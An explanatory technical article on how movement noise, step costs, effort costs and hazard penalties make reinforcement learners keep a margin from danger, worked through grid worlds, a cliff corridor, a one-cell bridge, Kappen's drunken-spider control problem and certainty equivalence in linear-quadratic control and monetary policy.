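# Movement noise and action costs as ways to make reinforcement learners cautious

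## How a reinforcement learner weighs danger against reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. Researchers have used the method to train game players, robot controllers and language models.

Designers usually mark a dangerous situation, such as a robot driving off a ledge or a drone hitting a wall, with a large negative reward and hope that the learner will stay well clear of it. Often that is not enough, and two additions can help. The first is movement noise, which occasionally makes a move end somewhere other than where the learner aimed. The second is a small penalty for each action. Either can produce behaviour that looks careful, but under the wrong conditions the action penalty can do the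 opposite. Predicting which will happen requires the model that underlies most of reinforcement learning.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. The states are the situations the learner can be in. In a grid world, the standard toy setting, each cell is a state. The actions are what the learner can do, such as step north, south, east or west. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

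"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Three slips in a row, for example, don't change a learner's chance of slipping on the next step.

*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) defines the reward this way, as a function of the state left, the action and the state reached, and requires every reward to be finite and bounded in size. The penalty for a fall has to depend on the state reached because the learner may have been aiming for a different one. Because the penalty is bounded, however large the designer makes it, the learner will still risk a fall if the chance of falling is small enough or the gain is large enough.

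A policy is a rule that gives the learner's action in each state. Niekum, in the lecture slides *Markov Decision Processes*, contrasts it with a plan, which is a fixed sequence of moves from start to goal. A plan is enough when every move goes as intended, but after one slip the learner is no longer on the planned path, and the remaining moves may take it anywhere. A policy still gives the learner an action after a slip because it covers every state, including those off the intended path.

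The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by one more factor of γ:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because transitions are random, the same policy gives different returns on different runs. The expected return is the average of these returns, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. This makes the standard learner risk-neutral, meaning that the spread of returns around the average doesn't affect which policy it prefers. For example, a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1.

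Discounting makes later rewards and dangers count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, explains that it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends and favours reaching goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a goal worth 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17, so a two-step detour lowers its value by about 0.02 even if steps carry no penalty. Penalties shrink in the same way, so with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that lies ten steps ahead counts as only about 35 now. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes it less odd to discount later danger, since it may never arrive.

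### The Bellman equation on one cell

To compare actions, the learner needs to know how good it is to stand in each state. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, given optimal behaviour. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

For a given action, the sum runs over every state s′ where the learner might land. For each state, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of being there, then multiplies the result by the chance of getting there. The value of the cell is the highest total among the actions.

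Hahsler's *MDP* gives the symbols numerical values in a coded example. The example uses a grid four cells wide and three high. The top right corner is a goal worth +1, and the cell directly beneath it is a hazard worth −1. Reaching either one ends the episode, which is a single run from start to finish. Every other move earns a reward of −0.04, and there is no discounting. The learner moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and at a right angle to it with probability 0.1 for each side. If it hits a wall, it stays where it was.

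Take the cell immediately west of the hazard. To its north lies a cell with a value of 0.958, one step from the goal. To its west is a wall. Suppose the learner aims north:

- With probability 0.8 it gets there, pays 0.04 and stands in a cell worth 0.958.
- With probability 0.1 it veers east into the hazard and loses 1.
- With probability 0.1 it bumps into the wall, pays 0.04 and is still in its own cell, worth 0.700.

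The total is 0.8 × 0.918 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.660 = 0.700. Completing the comparison requires the same sum for the other three actions, using Hahsler's values.

| Action | Chance of entering the hazard on this step | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 0.700 |
| West, into the wall | 0% | 0.681 |
| South | 10% | 0.455 |
| East | 80% | −0.647 |

Pushing against the wall is perfectly safe here. A learner that keeps doing so cannot fall, and it will eventually veer north or south, temporarily out of reach of the hazard. The optimal policy instead goes north, accepting a one-in-ten chance of falling for a gain of 0.019. The equation does not forbid entering the hazard. It multiplies the penalty by its probability and adds the result to the other terms, which can outweigh it.

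### Planning and learning

The value of the cell appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration starts with an estimate and updates it repeatedly. It first sets every cell's value to zero, then uses the right-hand side to compute new values for all the cells, and repeats the calculation with those new values. On Hahsler's grid, the values settled after 58 sweeps. In each cell, the optimal policy then takes the action with the largest total.

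That procedure is planning. It needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, and it never takes a step in the world. In *Project 3*, a programming assignment from the University of California, Berkeley, DeNero and Klein stress that a value-iteration program is not a reinforcement learner, because it computes a complete policy from its model before it interacts with the environment. Their students then write a Q-learning program, which starts with no model. It estimates the return from each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every move, using the reward it received and the state it reached. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also presents value iteration and Q-learning together, in the chapter on classical methods. What Murphy calls model-based reinforcement learning falls between the two approaches. The program first estimates the transition probabilities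 and rewards from experience, then plans with those estimates.

The difference matters a lot for rare dangers. Suppose one step in a hundred along a ledge ends in a fall. A planner has the figure 0.01 in its model from the start. A learner has to discover the danger from experience, and after fifty steps there is still a 60% chance that it has not fallen. In that case, its estimates don't include the danger. Learners also commonly take some random actions to explore, and one of these may cause a fall that has nothing to do with the ledge. DeNero and Klein warn their students that a Q-learner's average return will be lower than its estimates predict, partly because of those random actions and partly because of its poor performance in early episodes.

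The optimal policy depends only on the model, but whether a learner finds that policy, and how many times it falls along the way, also depend on the algorithm it uses.

### Two edits to the model

Movement noise changes the transition probabilities and leaves the rewards alone. It puts a gap between the intended action, which the policy chose, and the executed action, which actually takes place. If D(s′ | s, b) describes the noise-free world and q(b | a) is the chance that action b takes place when the policy chose a, the edited model is

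P(s′ | s, a) = Σ q(b | a) · D(s′ | s, b)

with the sum running over the possible executed actions b. On Hahsler's grid q is 0.8 for the intended direction and 0.1 for each side. Murphy describes the same thing from another angle: the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and a random input, and averaging over the random input gives back the transition probabilities. For the optimal policy it makes no difference whether the randomness sits in a slippery floor, a faulty motor or a line of code that the designer added on purpose. If the probabilities match, so does the policy.

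A charge on actions does the opposite. It changes the rewards and leaves the transitions alone. Here the vocabulary gets in the way, because people use the word "penalty" for three different charges:

- The step cost, c, falls due on every time step, whatever the learner does, waiting included.
- The effort cost, k, falls due only when the learner acts. Doing nothing avoids it.
- The hazard penalty, L, falls due when the learner enters a hazard state, whichever action took it there.

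(Control engineers add to the muddle. They flip the sign of the entire reward signal and call that the cost.) With all three charges in place the reward is

R(s, a, s′) = − c − k · [a is not "wait"] − L · [s′ is a hazard state]

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first term depends on nothing, the second on the action and the third on the landing place. That is why the three can push behaviour in different directions.

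Step costs and effort costs are easy to confuse. Hahsler labels the 0.04 a cost for each move, which sounds like an effort cost, but it is also a step cost because the learner on that grid cannot wait. Every action it can take before the end is a move, and even bumping into the wall costs 0.04. The two costs would differ if the learner had a "stay put" action. An effort cost would then let it stand still forever without penalty, while a step cost would penalize standing still as much as moving.

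DeNero and Klein's assignment lets students vary both movement noise and action costs on a single map. The map has a close exit worth +1, a distant exit worth +10, and a bottom row of cliff cells worth −10 each. Students may not change the map. They set the discount, the noise and a "living reward" for each time step, which is a step cost if negative. They try to find settings whose optimal policy heads for a particular exit, either along the cliff or around the top. Another target behaviour is to avoid both exits and the cliff indefinitely. Because the cliff penalty stays at −10, any difference in how cautious the policies are must come from the three settings.

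### A corridor beside a cliff

An even simpler map is enough to quantify the effects of movement noise and action costs. The learner starts at S and must reach G, ten cells to the east, along a row that borders a cliff.

```
upper row   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
edge row    S  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  G
cliff       x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x
```

The learner receives a penalty of c = 1 for every step and L = 100 for entering a cliff cell. There is no effort cost and no discounting. Any reward for reaching G is the same by every route, so it does not affect the comparison.

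The learner can walk straight along the cliff edge, which takes n = 10 steps and gives a return of −10, or move up one row, walk along it and come back down, which takes 12 steps and gives −12. Without movement noise, every move goes where the policy aims it, so neither route enters the cliff and the hazard penalty L affects neither return. The edge route is therefore better by 2 even if L is a million, and raising L alone does not make the learner keep farther from the edge.

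Without slips, the two routes' scores differ only because of the step cost. With c = 0 both would score zero, as would a route that first wandered back and forth along the upper row. With slips, the edge route's expected score also includes L multiplied by the chance of a fall, and above a certain slip probability the route with two extra steps scores higher.

Here, a cautious policy is one whose route stays farther from the hazard than the shortest route does, and the extra distance is its margin. The edge route has a margin of zero and the detour has a margin of one cell. The margin is measured on the route the agent would follow without noise, whatever happens on a particular run. DeNero and Klein also judge their students' policies by this noise-free route, even though each policy is optimal for a noisy world.

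One weakness of this working definition is that it suits maps better than other tasks. In one of Niekum's examples, a racing car's engine is cool, warm or overheated. Driving fast earns 2 per step and driving slowly earns 1, but driving fast with a warm engine overheats it and incurs a penalty of 10. One could say that a driver who goes slowly even when the engine is cool keeps a margin, counted in changes of state instead of cells. (With two steps left, the optimal policy keeps no such margin, because driving fast from cool is worth 3.5 and driving slowly is worth 3.) The larger problem is that a margin describes where the learner goes but not why. People also call an agent cautious for disliking a wide spread of outcomes, preparing for the worst case or slowing down in unfamiliar surroundings. A learner can take the upper row in this corridor without doing any of these things.

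## Why random slips make the optimal route keep its distance

In the corridor beside the cliff, the edge route of n = 10 steps is better than the 12-step detour if no move slips. Now suppose each step along the edge has probability p of slipping into the cliff cell below instead of reaching the next cell east. The penalty is still c = 1 for each step and L = 100 for a fall.

### The switching point in the corridor

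On the edge route, the learner makes ten moves with the cliff directly below it. Each one adds an expected loss of pL, so the whole route costs about

nc + npL = 10 + 1000p

On the detour, a slip from the upper row lands the learner on the edge row, where it can climb back. A single slip there never causes a fall, so the detour costs about

(n + 2)c = 12

The detour is cheaper once npL exceeds 2c, that is, once

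p > 2c / (nL) = 2 / 1000 = 0.002

At p = 0.001, the edge route costs 11 and the detour 12, so the optimal policy stays on the edge. Raising p to 0.01 increases the edge route's cost to 20 but leaves the detour's at about 12, so the optimal policy moves up a row.

These are first-order estimates, which keep the terms proportional to p and drop the smaller ones. They treat ten separate 1% chances as a 10% chance of falling, when the true figure is 9.6%. They also don't account for steps that the learner wastes after a slip or never takes because it has fallen. If a fall ends the run, the edge route's total at p = 0.01 is 19.1 instead of 20, which doesn't change the choice of route.

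At both slip probabilities, the learner is risk-neutral and maximises the average return. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, call this objective inadequate for applications where rare, very bad outcomes matter. At p = 0.001, for example, the learner falls off the cliff in about one run out of a hundred to save two steps. A learner that disliked large losses might well take the detour, but this one moves away from the edge only when the average loss from falling is greater than the loss from two extra steps.

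The comparison depends on the slip probability p and the hazard penalty L only through their product, pL. When p = 0, the product is zero for any L, so a bigger penalty had no effect in the noise-free corridor. With a little noise, the designer can use the penalty to move the learner to the upper row. At p = 0.001, raising L above 200 is enough.

The best route also depends on how much of the edge is left to walk. At p = 0.01, the expected penalty for walking r more cells along the edge is about 2r, while the penalty for climbing up, walking and coming down again is r + 2. Climbing is better only when r is more than 2, so a learner that slips down to the edge row will climb back up if it has six cells to go but walk on to the goal if it has one.

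### How the shape of the noise sets the width

The estimate for the detour assumed that a learner on the edge row can climb back without falling, but that depends on which way the slips go.

In many grid worlds, the learner can slip only at a right angle to its chosen direction. In *gridworld.py*, the program behind the Berkeley assignment, DeNero and Klein divide the noise equally between the two sides. EnvPool's *Toy Text* describes a slippery version of the standard cliff-walking task in which the learner moves in the intended direction or to either side, each with a probability of one third. Under a rule like this, a learner walking east can slip south, but a learner stepping north can slip only east or west. A learner that slips from the upper row to the edge row can therefore step back up with no chance of falling. One row of margin removes all the risk, and a second row would add two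 steps without making the route any safer.

Wind works differently because it can push the learner the same way whatever it was trying to do. In a grid from *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), the learner's move takes place first, and then, with probability 0.25, the wind carries it one more cell in a fixed direction. (The obstacles on that map block movement, so the wind can't actually blow the learner into one.)

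Suppose that in a taller version of the corridor, a push towards the cliff replaces the learner's move with probability q on every step, including steps away from the cliff. On the edge row one push is enough for a fall. One row up, it takes a push down to the edge row and then another push during the climb back, a chance of about q² per step. With d rows of margin the chance is about q^(d+1), so each extra row cuts the risk by roughly a factor of q. The expected cost of a route with d rows of margin is about

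(n + 2d)c + nLq^(d+1)

Adding the d-th row increases the action cost by 2c and reduces the expected loss from slips by about nLq^d, so it is worthwhile as long as nLq^d is greater than 2c. When 2c = 2 and q = 0.025, the first row reduces the expected loss by 25 but the second would reduce it by only 0.6, so the optimal margin is one row. At q = 0.1, the second row reduces the expected loss by 10 but the third would reduce it by only 1, so the optimal margin is two rows.

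| Rows of margin | Sideways slips, p = 0.1 | Pushes, q = 0.025 | Pushes, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 35 | 110 |
| 1 | **12** | **12.6** | 22 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.0 | **15** |
| 3 | 16 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

The table gives expected costs to first order, with the lowest-cost route in bold. On the edge row, a sideways slip at p = 0.1 and a push at q = 0.1 are equally dangerous, but one calls for a single row of margin and the other for two.

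First-order estimates are rough at such high probabilities. The 110 in the top row comes from adding ten 10% chances to get a certain fall, although about a third of runs along the edge would survive. The estimates also leave out the first step up from the start, when a push can cause a fall. Every route begins on the edge row and carries this risk, so the omission makes little difference to which route is best.

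Real test environments often mix the two shapes. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) uses a cliff grid where the intended move happens with probability 0.9, each sideways slip with probability 0.04 and a backward slip with probability 0.02. Stepping away from the cliff can therefore still end in a fall, but less often than walking alongside it. With those numbers in the corridor, an agent in the first upper row would fall only after a sideways slip followed by a backward slip, which has a probability of about 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 per step. Over ten steps the expected loss is 0.8, too little to justify moving up a second row.

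Noise can also vary from place to place. The cliff grid in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) has four weather conditions, three of them icy, and ice raises the slip probability at six cells near the cliff. The short path along the bottom is comparatively safe in clear weather, but ice often favours a detour through the upper rows. A planner will take that detour only if it predicts the ice. This is hard in the experiment because one icy condition has the same distribution of weather readings as clear weather, and the planners are tested only on that condition. A method that first fitted the slip probabilities and then planned with them lost more return, on average, than methods that trained their predictions on how good the resulting decisions were.

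### Aiming somewhere other than the goal

Slips also affect where it is best to aim. The slippery cliff walk that EnvPool describes starts in the bottom left corner, with the first cliff cell immediately to the east. If the learner aims north, it goes north with probability 1/3, bumps into the outer wall with probability 1/3 and lands in the cliff with probability 1/3. If it aims west, into the wall, it still goes north with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays where it is. Aiming west is strictly better because a fall also returns the learner to the start, so the two actions differ only in that aiming north risks the penalty of 100.

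Measuring the margin along a noise-free route has another weakness here. Without noise, a learner following that policy would push against the wall forever, so there would be no route to measure.

Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a small standard task in which the learner crosses ice with holes in it, has an even stranger case, a cell where the optimal action is to aim at a hole. The cell is on the four-by-four map, with one hole directly to its west and another directly to its east. By default, the learner again moves in the intended direction or slips to either side, each with probability 1/3. If it aims north or south, it falls in with probability 2/3, because both sideways slips end in a hole. If it aims at either hole, it falls in with probability only 1/3, because the sideways slips carry it north or south to safety.

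Gymnasium also lets the user change the chance of moving as intended. At 3/4, each sideways slip has a probability of 1/8, so aiming south carries a 25% risk and aiming at a hole a 75% risk, and the learner's behaviour looks sensible again. By default, the holes carry no penalty. Falling in ends the episode, and losing the chance of the +1 at the goal is enough to make the learner avoid them.

### The long way round in the 4×3 grid

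The grid that Hahsler coded comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The grid is a useful test of the corridor argument because it has walls, two exits and several routes. As before, the learner slips to each side with probability 0.1 and loses 0.04 of reward per step. The learner starts in the bottom left corner, the arrows show the optimal policy, and # marks a wall.

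```
→   →   →   +1
↑   #   ↑   −1
↑   ←   ←   ←
```

Without slips, there are two equally good five-move routes from the start cell to the goal, one around each side of the wall. With slips, the western route is better because it stays clear of the −1 cell until the end. In Hahsler's calculation, going north from the start, onto the western route, is worth 0.745, while going east is worth 0.671.

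Following those five moves as a fixed list would work much worse than following the policy. *Making Complex Decisions* gives the list just under a 33% chance of reaching the goal.

The choice is harder in the third cell of the bottom row, where the goal is three moves away (north, north and east). The optimal policy instead sends the learner west and around the wall, a route of seven moves. The table shows the expected return of each action, using Hahsler's values for the neighbouring cells and subtracting 0.04 for the step.

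| Action | Value of the intended cell (80%) | Values after the two sideways slips (10% each) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.695 | 0.700 and 0.651 | 0.651 |
| North | 0.700 | 0.695 and 0.428 | 0.633 |
| South, into the wall | 0.651 | 0.695 and 0.428 | 0.593 |
| East | 0.428 | 0.700 and 0.651 | 0.438 |

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, does the same calculation with the textbook's values and gets almost identical results, 0.6511 for going west and 0.6323 for the shortcut.

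The textbook correctly explains that the step cost is small compared with the penalty for ending up in the −1 cell by accident. The table also shows why going west from the third cell is better than going north, even though the cell to the north is worth slightly more. Aiming north risks a slip east into the bottom right corner, which is worth only 0.428. That corner lies directly below the −1 cell, and even the best action there, aiming west, has a 10% chance of slipping north into it. No action from the third cell can reach the −1 cell in one move, so the learner is avoiding a place where a later slip would be dangerous.

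Take a learner that always tries the shortcut from this cell and otherwise follows the optimal policy. It ends in the −1 cell on 12.2% of runs and needs 4.1 moves on average. Going west instead lowers the risk to 2.6% and raises the average to 8.4 moves. The 4.3 extra moves lower the average return by about 0.17. Each run that ends at +1 instead of −1 gains 2, so doing this on 9.6% of runs raises the average return by about 0.19. Going west therefore returns about 0.02 more on average, a gap small enough for a higher step cost to reverse the choice.

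Gao points out that this policy is conservative but could be more so. In the bottom right corner, for instance, pushing south against the wall would carry no risk, but the optimal policy aims west because that action has a higher value (0.428, compared with 0.410 for south, according to Hahsler).

A detour also needs time. *Making Complex Decisions* describes the same cell with a deadline. If only three moves remain, the learner must aim north to have any chance of reaching the goal, but with a hundred it has time to take the safe route. Adding noise may therefore fail to make the learner cautious if episodes are too short for the detour.

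### A bridge with no detour

In all these maps the learner could choose a safer route. DeNero and Klein's program also includes a bridge where it cannot:

```
 #   -100   -100   -100   -100   -100    #
+1     S      .      .      .      .    +10
 #   -100   -100   -100   -100   -100    #
```

The learner starts one move from an exit worth 1 and five moves from an exit worth 10. Every cell on the bridge has a hazard on both sides. Without noise, the optimal policy is to cross and collect the 10. DeNero and Klein tell their students that with the default noise of 0.2, a 10% chance of slipping to each side, the optimal policy does not cross.

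A version without discounting shows where the decision changes. Let p be the chance per move of slipping off either side. Crossing takes five exposed moves and turning back takes one, so the expected returns are

crossing: 110(1 − p)⁵ − 100

turning back: 101(1 − p) − 100

Crossing and turning back have equal value at p = 0.021. At p = 0.02, the learner crosses, although it will fall on nearly 10% of runs. At p = 0.022, it turns back and falls on about 2%. The assignment's discount of 0.9 lowers the switching point because it shrinks the value of the distant exit.

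More noise doesn't make the learner cross more carefully, because the bridge is one cell wide, with no other row to move to, and the learner has no slower, surer step available. The route across is the same at p = 0.02 as at p = 0. Turning back is risky too. At the default noise, the learner has a 20% chance of falling on the way to the near exit, because every action in the start cell risks a fall.

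DeNero and Klein's program has a cliff map with the same noise, the same penalty of 100 and the same exit worth 10. The cliff is on one side only, with a free row above the edge. The optimal policy takes the agent up to that row, along it and down at the exit, without risking a fall.

Some maps give the learner a choice of destination as well as route. In the volcano example from Stanford CS221's *MDPs*, a set of lecture slides, a traveller can head for a fine view worth 20 or a dull but safe spot worth 2, and falling into lava costs 50. The optimal policy is to head for the view when the slip probability is 0.1, but to go to the safe spot when it is 0.3. The user specifies only how the island behaves, and the algorithm works out the best actions. A designer who adds noise to get a wider path around the lava may therefore get a traveller who no longer goes to the view at all.

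## How the margin changes with the size and kind of noise

In the corridor, the margin could change only by whole rows, and only when the slip probability passed a threshold. Robot arms and drones can stop at any distance from an edge, and their errors vary in size, with small ones more common than large ones. Their best margin therefore changes continuously with the noise.

### Aiming short of a boundary

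Suppose the learner aims for a point on the safe side of a boundary, at a distance m from it. It lands at that point plus a random error, which follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each unit of margin costs c, perhaps because the reward is greatest at the boundary. Landing past the boundary costs L. The expected cost is

cm + L · Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

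Aiming a little farther back costs c per unit of distance. It also reduces the expected penalty, at a rate equal to L times the probability density of landing exactly on the boundary. At the best margin the two rates are equal:

c = L / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−m² / 2σ²)

Solving for m gives

m = σ · √( 2 ln( L / (cσ√(2π)) ) )

With L = 100, c = 1 and σ = 1, the best margin is about 2.7, and the learner lands past the boundary about once in 300 attempts. Doubling L raises the margin only to 3.0. Doubling c lowers it to 2.4, and doubling σ raises it to 4.9.

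The hazard penalty has little effect because it sits inside a logarithm and a square root. To double the margin from 2.7 to 5.4 using the penalty alone, a designer would have to raise L from 100 to about 6.3 million. Noise has a much larger effect, but only up to a point:

| Noise σ | Best margin | Chance of landing past the boundary | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.03% | 0.4 |
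| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 0.7% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 4.8% | 21.4 |
| 24 | 24.2 | 16% | 40 |
| 30 | 22.7 | 23% | 45 |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 50 |

The margin peaks when σ is about 24 and then shrinks, reaching zero when σ is just under 40. When errors are scattered this widely, aiming farther back hardly changes the chance of landing past the boundary. At σ = 40, even the first unit of margin costs 1 and reduces the expected penalty by slightly less than 1, so the learner aims at the boundary.

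Even below the peak, a learner that keeps a wider margin can have more accidents, because the margin grows more slowly than the noise. A learner with σ = 10 stays six times as far from the boundary as one with σ = 1 but crosses it about 15 times as often.

The best margin also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are uniform, all errors up to some maximum size are equally likely. With σ = 1 that maximum is 1.73, so a margin of 1.73 removes all the risk and is the best choice whether L is 100 or a million. The Laplace distribution makes large errors more common than the Gaussian does. With the same σ and L = 100, the best margin is 3.0, and every doubling of L adds 0.49. A designer who wants the hazard penalty to control the margin therefore needs noise that occasionally produces large errors.

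### The drunken spider

The aiming problem allows only one decision, but most moving learners can correct their course along the way. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) studies a problem with continuous steering. A drunk spider is walking home from a bar, swaying at random to the left and right. A lake lies in its path, and the spider can cross by a narrow bridge or take the longer way around.

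In Kappen's numerical version, the spider moves forward at a constant speed and controls only its sideways position, x. It starts at time −1, reaches the lake at time 0, passes it at time 4 and should be home, at x = 0, at time 5. The only dry ways past the lake are the bridge, between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, and the ground at x below −6. Steering sideways at speed u costs ½u² per unit of time, and entering the water has an infinite cost. The swaying adds a variance of ν (nu) per unit of time to the spider's position.

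Kappen estimated the cost from each starting position by simulating 1,000 paths. With ν = 0.001, an unsteered spider would typically drift about 0.06 sideways while crossing, which is less than half the width of the bridge. The estimates closely matched a calculation that ignored the noise. From starts above x = −6, the spider steers for the bridge, and from lower starts it goes around the lake. At −6, the two routes cost the same because each involves moving six units sideways in one unit of time, either before the lake or after it.

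With ν = 0.1, the typical drift is about 0.63, more than three times the full width of the bridge. Nearly all the simulated paths over the bridge ended in the water, so the estimates came from paths around the lake. The best place to start the detour also moved from the shoreline at −6 to a point away from the water. Kappen concluded that the noisy spider should walk around the lake and keep its distance from the shore.

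Noise can certainly cause such a switch, but ν = 0.1 is too low for it if the spider starts directly opposite the bridge. Because water has an infinite cost and steering has no speed limit, an optimally steered spider never falls in. Instead, more noise means more steering to stay on the bridge. For a bridge of width w that takes time T to cross, the expected steering cost is about

π²ν²T / (2w²)

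With ν = 0.1, w = 0.2 and T = 4, the steering cost is 4.9. On the detour, moving sideways to the end of the lake already costs at least 18, so crossing still costs much less. The simulation did not show this because paths that stay on the bridge by chance are far too rare to appear among 1,000 samples. At ν = 0.3, the steering cost rises to 44, which is more than the whole detour costs, so the spider should go around.

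### How noise acts through curvature

The same paper contains the equation that explains where noise changes the best action and where it doesn't. Let J(x, t) be the cost-to-go, the lowest expected cost from position x at time t until the end. It is the continuous counterpart of the value V in the Bellman equation, with the sign reversed. It satisfies

−∂J/∂t = min over u of [ f₀ + b · ∂J/∂x + ½ Tr(ν ∂²J) ]

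Here f₀ is the cost per unit of time and b is the velocity that results from action u. The last term is the entire direct effect of the noise. ∂²J is the curvature of the cost-to-go, and the trace, Tr, sums the contributions from the different directions. In one dimension the term is ½νJ″.

The slope of J doesn't appear in the noise term because pushes to the left and right are equally likely and cancel on a straight slope. Suppose the cost-to-go at three neighbouring points is 3, 4 and 5. If a random push moves a learner from the middle point to one of its neighbours, the average cost-to-go is still 4. Closer to a cliff, the values might be 4, 5 and 14. A random push from the middle point now raises the average from 5 to 9, because a push towards the cliff adds 9 and a push away from it subtracts only 1. Noise therefore raises the average cost-to-go near the cliff but not farther away, which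 gives the learner a reason to move away from the cliff.

Curvature can also be negative, and then noise lowers the cost-to-go. Kappen's example is a wall with two tiny openings, at x = 1 and x = −1. Without noise, x = 0 is the worst place between them because it is the farthest from both. With noise, a random push in either direction brings the traveller closer to an opening without any steering effort. If T is the time left before the wall, the optimal steering speed is

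u = (1/T) · ( tanh(x / νT) − x )

When ν = 1 and a traveller is at x = 0.5 with two units of time left, the formula gives u = −0.13, so the traveller steers back towards the middle, although there is solid wall straight ahead. With half a unit left, u = 0.52, and the traveller steers for the opening at x = 1. The best policy delays the choice of opening until the time left, T, is less than 1/ν. Without noise, the traveller would head for the nearer opening from the start. In this case, more noise makes the traveller aim at the obstacle for longer.

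### A case where noise changes nothing

Noise matters near the cliff because the curvature of the cost-to-go varies there. If the curvature were the same everywhere, noise would raise the cost-to-go equally everywhere and give the learner no reason to prefer one place to another.

This happens when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is additive, meaning that its size depends on neither the state nor the action. Suppose a vehicle is at distance x from the centre of its lane. It makes a correction u, and a random gust w with variance σ² then shifts it. The cost is the square of its final distance from the centre plus the square of the correction. On average this is

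(x + u)² + u² + σ²

The variance is a separate term that u cannot change, so from x = 10 the best correction is −5 whether σ is zero or a hundred. Kappen gets the same result in continuous time and describes it as a general property of linear-quadratic control.

Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the decision-maker can act as if future disturbances were certain to equal their averages. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, traces the principle to Simon in 1956 and Theil in 1958. The principle affected how central bankers thought about interest rates. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) explains that most policy models had linear economies, quadratic objectives and additive shocks, so uncertainty about future shocks could not justify a more cautious policy.

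The designer's choice of penalty therefore affects whether noise makes a reinforcement learner more cautious. If the only penalty for danger is the square of the distance from the lane's centre, additive noise won't make the learner more cautious, however strong the noise is. A penalty that begins abruptly at the edge of the road does produce a margin. Real machines often break the result's conditions in other ways. For instance, a motor's maximum force makes the dynamics nonlinear.

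### Noise that grows with the action

So far the noise has been the same size whatever the learner did, but in practice it often varies with the action. Hard throws usually scatter more than gentle ones, and a large dose of an unfamiliar drug has a less predictable effect than a small one.

Let the outcome of action u be θu, where θ is a random multiplier with mean b and variance s², and let the target be y. The loss is the squared miss, (θu − y)², and its average is

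(bu − y)² + s²u²

The second term acts like a charge on acting that grows with the square of the action, although the designer has added no such charge. The best action is

u = by / (b² + s²)

With b = 1 and y = 10, a learner without noise would choose u = 10. If s² = 0.25, the best action is u = 8. This action falls short of the target by 2 on average, but its expected loss is 20, compared with 25 for u = 10.

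Additive noise with a variance of 25 would scatter the outcomes of u = 10 just as widely, but the best action would still be 10. With multiplicative noise, the learner can reduce the scatter by choosing a smaller action. ν then depends on u in the cost-to-go equation, so the noise term directly affects which action is best.

*Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) introduced this argument to economics, using the case of a government that doesn't know exactly how strongly its policies will work. Banque de France illustrates the principle with Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell's advice to start with a smaller dose of a medicine when unsure of its potency. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), the economist and central banker Alan Blinder summarized the advice as to work out the right response without uncertainty "and then do less".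 Blinder considered this extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust.

Correlation can stop noise from making the learner cautious. Suppose the outcome also depends on an additive shock that tends to be low when θ is high. A strong action then partly cancels the shock. If the covariance between θ and the shock is −5, the best action in the example rises from 8 to 12, which is more than the learner would do without any noise.

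Over many steps, the direction of the effect also depends on what the noise is proportional to. *Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) considers linear systems in which random factors multiply both the state and the action. In the simplest version, the learner is at distance x from a target, pays x² + u² per step and moves to

(1 + δ)x + (1 + γ)u

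where δ and γ are independent random variables with mean zero. The optimal action is always −k times the distance, and the gain k depends on the noise:

| Noise | Optimal gain k |
|---|---|
| None, or additive noise of any size | 0.62 |
| Proportional to the action (γ has variance 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Proportional to the distance (δ has variance 0.25) | 0.69 |

Noise proportional to the action makes the learner correct more gently. When the noise is proportional to the distance from the target, the learner corrects harder, because being far away now means larger disturbances at the next step. If δ has a variance of 1 or more, no policy keeps the total cost finite. Which policy is cautious depends on whether the danger lies in acting strongly or in being far from the target.

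The random multiplier can also represent uncertainty about a motor's strength. Even if the motor responds consistently, a controller that doesn't know its strength faces the same expected loss as one whose motor varies. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) uses this equivalence. It resamples a limited set of data to see how much the estimated model varies, then designs the controller as if that variation were noise in the system. Unlike additive noise, this multiplicative noise changes the optimal gain.

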